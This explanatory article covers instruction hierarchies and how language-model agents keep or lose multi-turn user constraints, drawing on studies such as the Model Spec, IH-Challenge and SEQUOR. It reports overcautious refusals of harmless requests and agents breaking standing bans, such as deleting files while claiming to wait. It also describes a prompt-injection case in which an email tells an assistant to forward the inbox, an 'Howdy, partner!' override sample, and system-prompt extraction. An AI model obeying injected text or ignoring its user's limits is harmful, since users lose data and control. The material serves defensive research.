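# Instruction hierarchy and sequential instruction following in language models: where multi-step user constraints break down

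## What a model reads and what makes it stop

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources that can give a language model instructions, which settles which instruction to follow when two conflict. Sequential instruction following is the ability to follow instructions about a task's result and also about how the work proceeds, such as "answer before you do anything", "only if the test fails", or "stop after three attempts". Both became practical problems once companies turned chat models into agents, which use tools to carry out tasks for a user over many steps. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's failure to keep answering in French, because an agent that overlooks "don't delete anything yet" can delete a user's folder.

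A constraint is a requirement on how the model does a task. If the task is "fix the bug," then "reproduce it first" is a constraint. A standing instruction is one that the user means to apply beyond the next reply, until it expires or the user withdraws it. The first difficulty with standing instructions is that the model has no obvious place to store them.

### One text, read again at every turn

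A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a chat, the text is the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. The program may insert replies into that history that Claude never wrote. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, which adds each new message to the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged. Providers reuse the computation for the unchanged text, which saves money but doesn't alter what the model reads. Anthropic is also testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers for a few minutes, so that programs only need to send the new messages.

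A turn here means one user message and the model's reply, including any actions in that reply. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* instead counts every round of tool use as a turn, so its example of repairing a failing test takes four turns by that definition but only one by the definition used here.

Every message carries a role, a label for where it came from. In the raw text, a role is just a word between special markers. OpenAI's (2025) guide to Harmony, the format its gpt-oss models read, lists five roles. The system role holds settings such as the date, and the developer role holds the instructions and tools from the product's builder. The user role holds what the person types, the assistant role holds the model's own output, and the tool role holds the results of commands and searches. The roles also form a ranking for cases of conflict, which the next section covers.

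A role label records only where a message came from, not whether an instruction in it is in force, finished or cancelled. "Don't delete anything" from forty messages back looks the same whether or not the user has since lifted it, so the model has to work out which rules currently apply each time it reads the conversation. It has little else to go on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction.

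Even the model's own reasoning may not stay in its context. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer, and to keep it only while tool calls are still in progress. If the model reasoned "I must wait for approval before deleting" but left that out of its visible reply, at the next turn it would have only the user's original words to go by. Codex, by contrast, sends reasoning back in encrypted form.

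Software can store rules outside the model, but the model still receives them as text among other text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the full content of a file named CLAUDE.md into every request. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that memory features work in much the same way, inserting notes from one conversation at the start of the next. Changes to the rules are also added as text. When a Codex user switches the approval setting partway through a session, Bolin reports, the software appends a new developer message and leaves the old one in place. The model then reads two sets of permission rules and has to treat the later one as current.

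All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window also has to hold the model's reply. Current flagship Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but an agent that opens large files and runs commands with long output can fill that. The software then replaces the history with a short summary (compaction), which can leave out an instruction.

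### How a reply ends, and how a loop ends

A model produces a reply token by token until it produces a token that marks an end, and the software then stops generation. Harmony has one such token for a finished answer and another for a tool call that is ready to run. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the equivalents for Claude, along with other causes of stopping, such as a length limit, a full context window or a refusal by a safety classifier.

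The end marker is a token like any other, so its probability depends on the text before it. Models learn when to end a turn, and a pattern in the preceding text can make them do so at the wrong moment. Anthropic documents that developers who add user text after each tool result sometimes get empty replies, because the history then shows the user speaking after every result and Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern.

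To run a command, the model in an agent must write a structured request called a tool call. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the request, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop typically ends when the model sends a message with no tool call. GitHub describes the harness of its Copilot command-line agent as "purely mechanical" in this respect, meaning that whether the loop continues depends on what the model writes. Anthropic's sample harness is about twenty lines of code and repeats the loop only if the model's last reply ended in a tool call.

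A harness can also end the loop by itself. Anthropic's agent kit can cap rounds of tool use and spending, but sets neither cap by default. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions, mostly from Joshi's own desktop harness, and gives that harness's limit as about 100 steps. A harness can also block a single tool call. In Anthropic's kit, the model then receives a rejection instead of a result, and usually tries another way or reports that it cannot proceed.

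An agent waits or stops by ending its turn, which means sending a message with no tool call so that control returns to the user. It has no idle state in which it can watch for a signal. A reply can contain both text and a tool call, so a model can write "I'll hold off until you approve" and still fail to wait because it includes a deletion command in the same message.

Stopping means starting no further action. Joshi's test for a Stop button is that once the harness accepts the stop command, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. An action already under way may still continue. In one mode of Joshi's harness, interrupting a 30-second command produced an immediate report that it had aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. If the user types a message during a run, some harnesses hold it until the next turn and others insert it at the next step, so the model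 may choose its next tool call without having seen a hurried "wait!"

### Checkers and judges

Researchers measure compliance, meaning whether the model's behaviour satisfies an instruction, by getting a verdict for every constraint on every response. A checker is a program that gives the verdict when the constraint can be tested by counting or matching, such as a word limit, a banned phrase or a forbidden command. A judge is a language model that gives the verdict when the constraint concerns meaning. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check formatting, wording and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to judge semantic, business and legal constraints. The judge's agreement with human annotation was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between humans.

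To judge whether an agent followed instructions, evaluators need the trace, the ordered record of what the user said and what the model said and did, as well as the final answer. Finished code looks the same whether or not the agent reproduced the bug before fixing it. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies checkers and judges to both the code and the trace in 358 programming tasks, with about eight constraints per task. The best of its 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied everything on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. Results in this field can look good or poor depending on which of these two measures a study reports.

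Judges make mistakes, and they make more of them on long traces. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 18 models with human labels on research reports and on coding traces that averaged 49,400 tokens. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied requirements that a judge recognises and the share of violated ones, so guessing scores 50. On coding traces the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, close to the 90.5 that human annotators scored against the final agreed labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 overall but 72.1 on requirements about tool use. In one example, a hidden rule forbade the assistant to reveal secrets or to mention the rule. The assistant refused to reveal a key and cited the rule as its reason. The judge was asked only whether the assistant had kept the rule hidden,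 but it passed the assistant for refusing to reveal the key.

Instruction following seems especially hard to judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 cases, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed well with them on whether a coding agent had damaged its environment or exhausted resources. The models struggled to judge whether the agent had followed instructions, because that required tracking every action from start to end.

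Judging errors distort compliance scores. If a judge correctly identifies 90% of satisfied constraints and 90% of violated ones, a model that complies 95% of the time will score 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), and one that complies 70% of the time will score 66%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20. A difference of two or three points between models deserves little weight when a judge's scores are the only evidence for it.

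### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies token by token. OpenAI recommends ending these examples with the marker for a finished answer, so the model learns when to stop as well as what to write.

Preference learning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. A person or a model picks the better reply in each pair, and training makes replies like it more likely. The preferred reply may be one that waited for permission when the other went ahead, but the data doesn't include the reason it was preferred.

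Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a checker or a judge, and Peng and colleagues warn that a judge's errors can affect the model's later behaviour.

### A folder clean-up

A user might ask an agent to tidy a downloads folder, but first to say what is taking up the space, and add "do nothing until you have answered". The agent looks through the folder, replies that old videos fill most of it, and ends its turn. The user then tells it to start sorting, but "don't delete anything until I tell you to". In the third message the user adds "only touch files older than a year", and in the fourth writes "forget the age limit".

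| After turn | Constraints in force | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the answer has satisfied "do nothing until you have answered" | Begin the clean-up |
| 2 | No deletion until the user says so | Move or rename any file, delete none |
| 3 | No deletion until the user says so; only files older than a year | Move or rename files older than a year, delete none |
| 4 | No deletion until the user says so | Move or rename any file, delete none |

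The same rules apply after turn 4 as after turn 2, but the model has more text to read. The conversation now contains three constraints and one cancellation, and only one constraint still holds. To derive the table from this text, the model has to answer seven questions.

Every instruction here came from the user, but instructions can come from other sources. One of the files might contain the line "delete this folder after 30 days", which would reach the model under the tool role, or the developer's instructions might tell the model to remove duplicates as soon as it finds them.

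Instructions differ in how long they last. "Do nothing until you have answered" expired within a turn, but the ban on deletion has no end date and should apply as firmly in turn 40 as in turn 2.

The agent had to answer before changing anything in the folder. It could hardly answer without looking inside first, so "nothing" cannot have included reading. A harder case is an agent that answers and starts moving files in the same reply. This satisfies the wording of the instruction but leaves the user no chance to react.

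The instruction applies only to files of a certain age, so the model has to check each one. The user never specified whether age is counted from the day a file arrived or the day someone last changed it.

When a user prohibits an action "until I tell you to", only the user can lift the prohibition. A checker can establish from the trace whether a deletion came before the user's next message. A judge has to decide whether "looks good", typed under a list of sorted files, gives permission to delete them, and people might well disagree about it.

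When the user says "forget the age limit", the limit is cancelled, but the sentence that set it is still in the text. The agent may relapse into following it and keep skipping newer files. It may also take the message as a general loosening of its instructions and start deleting files.

The user set no stopping condition (an event, limit or command at which the work must end), and "tidy" has no natural end point. Once the files are in order and only deletions remain, the agent has no permitted actions left, so it should list what it would delete and end its turn.

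## Priority: whose instruction wins

Under an instruction hierarchy, a model should follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a maths tutor. The developer has told the model to help without giving away answers, and a student asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and "just give me the answer pretty please". The developer outranks the student, so the model should factor the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and ask what value of x makes that true. A request for hints in Spanish wouldn't conflict with the developer's instruction, so the ranking wouldn't matter.

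Most research on instruction hierarchies is motivated by concern about attacks, but the subject only partly overlaps with security. The student isn't attacking anything, yet the model still has to choose whom to obey. Many protections also don't depend on ranking instructions. A harness that blocks deletion commands protects the user's files even when the model has obeyed the wrong message. Some attacks don't involve competing instructions either. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, often don't contradict any earlier instruction.

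### The 2024 proposal

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI mainly wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. In their example, a user asks an email assistant to show the latest message. The message contains a greeting followed by an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the assistant does so. They traced the problem to models giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions, and compared this to an operating system in which every program has full control of the machine.

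To remedy this, they ranked messages by source. The system message, which in their scheme held the developer's instructions, came first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and tool results. The comparison with operating systems is limited, because an operating system enforces its privileges in code, whereas training only makes a model less likely to obey the wrong message.

A model that ignored everything below the top level would be safe from injection but nearly useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore called a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fitted the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it conflicted with them or was unrelated to them. For a chatbot that sells cars, "speak in spanish" is aligned, while "Sell me a car for $1" and a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation are both misaligned. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it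 can and refuse only when it cannot otherwise proceed.

To create training data for aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", and split them into pieces. They spread the pieces across the levels of the hierarchy and trained the target model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In one example, the system message contains a request for the main verbs in some sentences, and those sentences include a claim that the model is now a greeting bot and must output "Howdy, partner!" The correct reply is still the list of verbs, "are, output".

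Training a model to act as if it hadn't seen something can also teach it to say untrue things. For example, when a user asks what the first message of the chat contains, one target reply is that the user's own message is the first.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data. Its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and its robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. The data treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool's output as misaligned. This is a crude assumption for an agent, since a user may well ask it to open a setup guide and follow the steps.

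### OpenAI's current rule

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The current order of levels dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the ranking as follows.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
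| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages | Root |
| Developer | The builder of the product, or defaults in the Model Spec | Root, system |
| User | The person using the product, or defaults in the Model Spec | Root, system, developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | The model's own messages, tool results, quoted text | Not an instruction unless a higher level makes it one |

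The model should gather every instruction that might be relevant, then drop any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one. A recipe app's assistant should therefore turn down a question about sports news, even if its developer never mentioned sport. The model should also drop any instruction that looks like a mistake or that a later message at the same level has superseded.

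The rule about later messages matters most for sequential instructions. A later message supersedes an earlier instruction if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context. When it is unclear if the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as relevant. This default is cautious when the earlier instruction prohibited an agent from doing something, but it may be reckless when the instruction gave the agent permission.

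Text in the bottom row can gain authority by delegation. If a user asks an agent to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, the wiki's instructions count. But if the page also includes an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, the agent should check with the user first, because someone may have tampered with the page. In October 2025 OpenAI added that relevant tool outputs can sometimes carry implicit authority, if following them fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. In the 2024 training data, no instruction from a tool counted.

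The same edition requires an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy", which sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first lists the flights, the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether that is right. The agent must then keep to the agreed scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or developer can widen it. Every scope must have an end time, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent hands work to other agents, they inherit the limits, including any later request to stop.

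A scope of autonomy specifies what the agent may do now and when it has to stop, which a ranking doesn't. OpenAI suggests storing it as a structured record with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that software can enforce it. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" would fit easily in such a record.

OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged." The principle that a model should limit and report its side effects moved from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz also found a new note that the model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.

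The new edition also separates what users have said from what the model has inferred about them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to, and that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The 2024 proposal did not rank a single user's wishes in this way.

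### IH-Challenge

OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Reinforcement learning could close the gap: researchers generate conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the model for following the right one. OpenAI found three pitfalls in doing this naively and built a training set called IH-Challenge to avoid them.

A model can break a higher-ranked instruction because the instruction is too complicated, so a low reward doesn't necessarily show that the model got the priority wrong. IH-Challenge therefore uses instructions that are trivial to follow, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'". Judges also make mistakes, especially when a conflict is subtle, so IH-Challenge uses a short Python program to check whether the reply satisfies the higher-ranked instruction. Models can also learn shortcuts, such as refusing everything so that they never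 obey the wrong source. The tasks in IH-Challenge are chosen so that no such shortcut earns a high reward on all of them.

Each task consists of an instruction from a higher-ranked role, a message from a lower-ranked role that tries to get the model to break it, and the model's reply. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and generated fresh adversarial examples as training went on. OpenAI calls the result GPT-5 Mini-R. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. OpenAI's own breakdown is more uneven:

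| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TensorTrust attacks, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Avoiding needless refusals on IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals on TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
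| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

In the first row, failures fell from 17 in 100 conflicts to 5. This is a large gain from such simple material, and it carried over to tests that look little like the training tasks. But the model did no better on conflicts between system and developer instructions, so it hasn't learned a skill that works equally well for every pair of ranks.

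The training also lowered the model's win rate and preference score by five or six points, although OpenAI lists both under the heading "No capability regressions". The heading does fit the scores on hard science questions and competition maths, which barely moved. A model can answer as many exam questions as before and still write replies that people or judges like less, so a developer would have to decide whether better obedience is worth that drop in preference.

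Other training sets address unreliable judges differently. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce its correct reply. Preference learning can then contrast the reply that obeys the higher-ranked source with the one that obeys the lower-ranked source, without a judge to grade them. VerIH, a training set of system and user instructions with checkable answers, trains the model to determine priority by reasoning about how the user's request relates to the system's instructions before it answers.

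### How much a role label counts

*Control Illusion*, which Geng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is much more pessimistic. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs of conflicting instructions about simple formatting. Putting one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message didn't reliably determine which one a model followed. The models favoured some types of constraint over others, regardless of which message they were in. Backing from an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than placement in the system message did. A likely explanation is that models learn to defer to authority and consensus from enormous amounts of human writing, and learn about role labels only later, from far less data.

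IHEval, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, produced similar results. The best open model tested resolved only 48% of instruction conflicts correctly.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's. The models in *Control Illusion* are older than GPT-5 Mini, which already handled 83% of developer–user conflicts before its extra training. Together the studies suggest that how well a model prioritizes instructions by role depends on its training, and that targeted training can improve this a lot. But OpenAI doesn't separately report scores for messages that appeal to authority or consensus, so GPT-5 Mini-R might still obey a user who writes "the whole team has agreed that you can skip this".

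Scores on a broader test show the same improvement across generations. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. GPT-4o complied on 72%, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The models that reason before answering did better than others of about the same age, which fits the idea behind VerIH, though most of these prompts test something other than priority. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise.

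A single score also doesn't show why a model failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates failures to identify a conflict, resolve it, and carry out the resolution. In one of Guo and Wolfe's prompts, a developer has set up "HaikuBot", which must always answer with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A model might fail to identify the conflict, or identify it but follow the user. It might also settle on one haiku but add a friendly sentence of explanation, which still breaks the developer's rule. Better training on which instructions take priority would help with the second failure and perhaps the first, but the third is a lapse in ordinary instruction following, which OpenAI tried to exclude from IH-Challenge by keeping its instructions simple.

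Adherence to the hierarchy also falls over several turns, according to work on IHDec. Single-reply tests such as IH-Challenge can't detect this decline. The Model Spec Evals prompts are also short conversations, though Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer ones and tool use.

### When every instruction comes from the same person

Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could mishandle the folder clean-up. A ranking of sources resolves a conflict only if the conflicting instructions have different ranks. In the clean-up, the ban on deletion, the age limit and the cancellation of the age limit all came from the user, so they have the same rank.

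This tie is probably the normal case, because developers write their instructions before the conversation starts and can't know that a user will want to see the plan first or will change their mind after the third file. Constraints on how the work proceeds mostly come from the person watching it. One exception is a developer's rule that the agent must always ask before spending money, which the ranking protects from a user who would rather skip it. But for most multi-step constraints, who gave an instruction doesn't determine whether it is still in force.

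The Model Spec breaks ties between instructions at the same level by time rather than source, so a later message supersedes an earlier one. This works well when a user asks for French and then for English. It is harder to apply when the later message affects only part of the earlier one. If a user writes "only touch files older than a year" and then "sort last week's screenshots too", the second message makes an exception for the screenshots and presumably leaves the limit in place for everything else. The model has to work out how far the two instructions overlap before it can apply the rule. This is easier when the user explicitly cancels an instruction, though models can still return to following the cancelled instruction.

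Priority is harder to determine when a user types "wait" and then "continue". Suppose the agent is sorting the downloads folder under the ban on deletion. "Wait" comes from the same user as the request to sort, so ranking instructions by source doesn't determine which one to follow. The agent should pause because "wait" is the later instruction, then resume when the user types "continue" because that is later still.

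So far the rule about later messages gives the right result, but only if the agent takes "wait" to suspend the request to sort, not cancel it. "Continue" contains no task and refers back to that request, so if "wait" had cancelled it, there would be nothing to continue. The ban on deletion never conflicted with "wait", and it should still hold after "continue".

Now suppose that just before the user typed "wait", the agent had written "I've found 40 duplicates and I'm ready to delete them". "Continue" might now mean "yes, delete them", or it might only mean "carry on sorting". The agent's message has no authority in the Model Spec, but the user's instruction can't be understood without it. For unclear cases, the Model Spec advises agents to avoid harm that the user can't reverse and to ask before any potentially harmful action. The agent should therefore go on sorting and ask about the duplicates,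 because of the risk of deletion rather than the instruction hierarchy.

The hierarchy does help if the word "continue" comes from a web page or a tool result. It has no authority there, so the agent should keep waiting. But this depends on accurate role labels. OpenAI defines the user role as holding what end users type, but also as a catch-all for other data meant for the model. If a harness automatically sent "continue" under the user role whenever the agent paused, the agent would appear to have the user's permission even though the user hadn't typed anything.

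## Persistence: how long an instruction keeps being followed

Persistence is continued compliance with a standing instruction for as long as it is in force. "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" is of little use if the agent obeys it for three turns and then deletes a file on the fourth. Persistence depends on retention, which means that the instruction is still in the text the model reads and hasn't been lost to compaction. In most of the experiments below, though, models broke instructions that were still in that text.

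Persistence is desirable only until the user withdraws the instruction. *StateWise* (2026) found that training on constraints in single prompts made models more persistent, but also more likely to resume following cancelled instructions.

### From one turn to fifty

Researchers can measure persistence per turn or per conversation. Per-turn accuracy is the share of conversations in which the reply at a given turn satisfies every constraint then in force. Whole-conversation success is the share with no violation at any turn. The per-turn figure may matter most to a user who asked for short answers, but a user who banned file deletion needs the whole-conversation figure, because one violation in fifty turns is enough to lose the files.

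A model's per-turn compliance rate can be much higher than the share of conversations it completes without a violation. If a model complies on 99% of turns and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 turns without a violation in about 60% of conversations (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per turn, that share falls to under 8%. To get through 90% of 50-turn conversations without a violation, the model would have to comply on 99.8% of turns.

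Errors in real conversations are correlated. Some constraints are hard for a given model, so it breaks them repeatedly in the same conversation while never breaking easier ones. A reply that violates a rule also stays in the text, where the model may imitate it. Both effects concentrate failures in fewer conversations. In 50-turn conversations, an average compliance of 99% per turn could mean that 50% of conversations have no failures, if none has more than one, or that 99% have none, if one in a hundred fails on every turn. Compliance can also decline as a conversation goes on, so a rate measured in a short test may overestimate compliance in a long conversation.

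Early tests were too short to show how long a model keeps following an instruction. Multi-IF, which He and colleagues released in 2024, extended single-prompt tests of formatting rules to three turns in several languages. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which the model's performance determines the length of the conversation. A simulated user adds, changes and removes constraints, switches topics and returns to old ones, and ends the conversation only after repeated failures. GPT-5 had the best stability score, 66.40%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.59 points lower.

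Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of EvolIF under the same title. In that version, GPT-5 lasted 18.54 turns on average, while middling models' performance dropped sharply after 10 to 15. Even the best models corrected themselves after fewer than 30% of their errors. This low recovery rate suggests that failures cluster, because if errors were independent, a model would comply as often after a failure as at any other time.

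### Fifty turns of constraints from real chats

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements of how instruction following declines over time. They extracted constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" from a collection of a million real chats from 2023. They kept a constraint only if it made sense for most tasks, if models rarely satisfied it by default, and if three judges usually agreed on whether a reply satisfied it. This left 1,446 constraints.

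The researchers then simulated 200 users with 50 questions each. They asked the models the same questions under seven schedules for introducing constraints, which gave 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. The seven schedules come from five regimes, two of which the researchers ran at intervals of both five and ten turns. A turn counts as a success only if the reply satisfies every active constraint.

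| Regime | What the user does | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one constraint at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Tuples | Gives three constraints at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Add | Gives one at the start, then adds two more | 63% | 40% |
| Replace | Swaps the constraint for a new one every 5 or 10 turns | Accuracy recovers at each swap | Up to 12% |
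| Everything | Adds and replaces constraints at random | 27% | 9% |

The best model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The paper's abstract reports drops of more than 11%, 40% and 9%, which are close to this model's results and much smaller than the averages. The typical model in the study lost over a quarter of its accuracy with just one constraint.

The 63% fall in the Add regime is partly because the task gets harder, from one constraint at turn 1 to three at turn 50. Comparing Add with Tuples, which gives all three constraints at the start, is fairer once Add has also reached three. From then on, accuracy was lower in Add, even though its later constraints were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. This matters because people often add rules as they see what the model is doing, like the user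 in the folder clean-up.

The Replace regime helps explain the decline. When the user swapped an old constraint for a new one, average accuracy returned to about its turn 1 level, even at turn 41. Compliance therefore falls because more text has followed the instruction, not because a long conversation makes a model generally worse at following instructions. However, accuracy fell faster after each swap than it had after the first turn. The study doesn't establish why, but the cause may be the many earlier replies written to satisfy older constraints.

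Some of the decline could have occurred because the researchers dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, and in Single and Tuples those turns contained the rules. This can't explain the 27% fall in Everything, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant replies in a separate test, but such errors lower the scores at turn 1 as well as at turn 50, so they are an unlikely cause of the decline.

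The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Ten of the eleven were open models, several of them small, and the eleventh was a light version of Gemini. The results show that decline is common among models like these, but the rate for the strongest current models could be much lower.

### Too many rules or too many turns

A model can break a constraint late in a conversation because the constraint was given long ago or because the model has many constraints to satisfy. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured the effect of the number of constraints alone by giving 15 models between one and twelve in a single prompt. Programs checked every constraint.

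Models satisfied a single constraint about 72.0% of the time, and each additional constraint multiplied the chance of satisfying any given one by about 0.922. With eight constraints, they satisfied each one about 41% of the time but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell below 50% success at seven constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. Planning before writing didn't help, and retries or self-correction let models handle only one or two more constraints.

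Vasileva found that failures within a model were nearly independent, so a model's success rates roughly multiply. But multiplying the overall average gives the wrong answer here, as it does for turns. 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%, but the observed rate is 5.7%, probably because most successes come from a few strong models and easier combinations of constraints.

The same multiplication can explain much of the difference between Single and Tuples in SEQUOR. Suppose the chance of satisfying one constraint falls from 90% to 70% over 50 turns. With three such constraints whose failures are independent, the chance of satisfying all three falls from 73% to 34%. That drop is nearly twice as large in percentage points, although the chance of satisfying each constraint falls at the same rate as before.

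*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of constraints and the length of the conversation, and found an effect only for the number of constraints. It spread one to three formatting constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and scored only the final reply, which had to satisfy all of them. Tasks were kept only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve them within eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these 1,245 tasks, and the average across models was 25.1%.

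These low scores mostly reflect difficulty that was present from the start, rather than poor persistence. Models passed only 33.4% of tasks with a single constraint because the constraints themselves were hard, such as one type that requires a keyword at an exact word position. The pass rate was 20.5% with two constraints and 12.5% with three. Conversation length had no detectable effect, and models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last one.

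Models did much better on a second set of tasks, with requirements such as keeping up a persona or writing for a certain audience. They satisfied 90.6% of the individual requirements, and their pass rates for whole tasks ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 came first. Switching on reasoning helped on the formatting tasks, raising the score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

SEQUOR and COMPLEXIF report different effects of conversation length partly because one used ten turns and the other fifty. They also differ in where the earlier replies came from. In COMPLEXIF, stronger models wrote them, so the tested model's own mistakes were never in the context. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, including any that broke the rules.

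Results for newer models are scarce. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition, though accuracy fell further on database, action and maths tasks. Spreading a task across several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 percentage points across eight models. The study measures whether a model solves the task, not whether it keeps to a rule, but it suggests that the newest models handle long coding conversations much better than the averages in SEQUOR imply.

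### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that over a long conversation models stop following rules that forbid something but keep following rules that require something. In the experiment, a model investigates a simulated failure in a web application. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight formatting rules inside. The user then asks a few specific questions, and after that mostly tells the model to continue. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, which a program checks against the rules.

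Gamage tested 12 models but recorded results for each rule for only four of them. The table shows the percentage of summaries that followed each rule at turn 5 and at turn 25, with each percentage based on 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
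| End with a fixed tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
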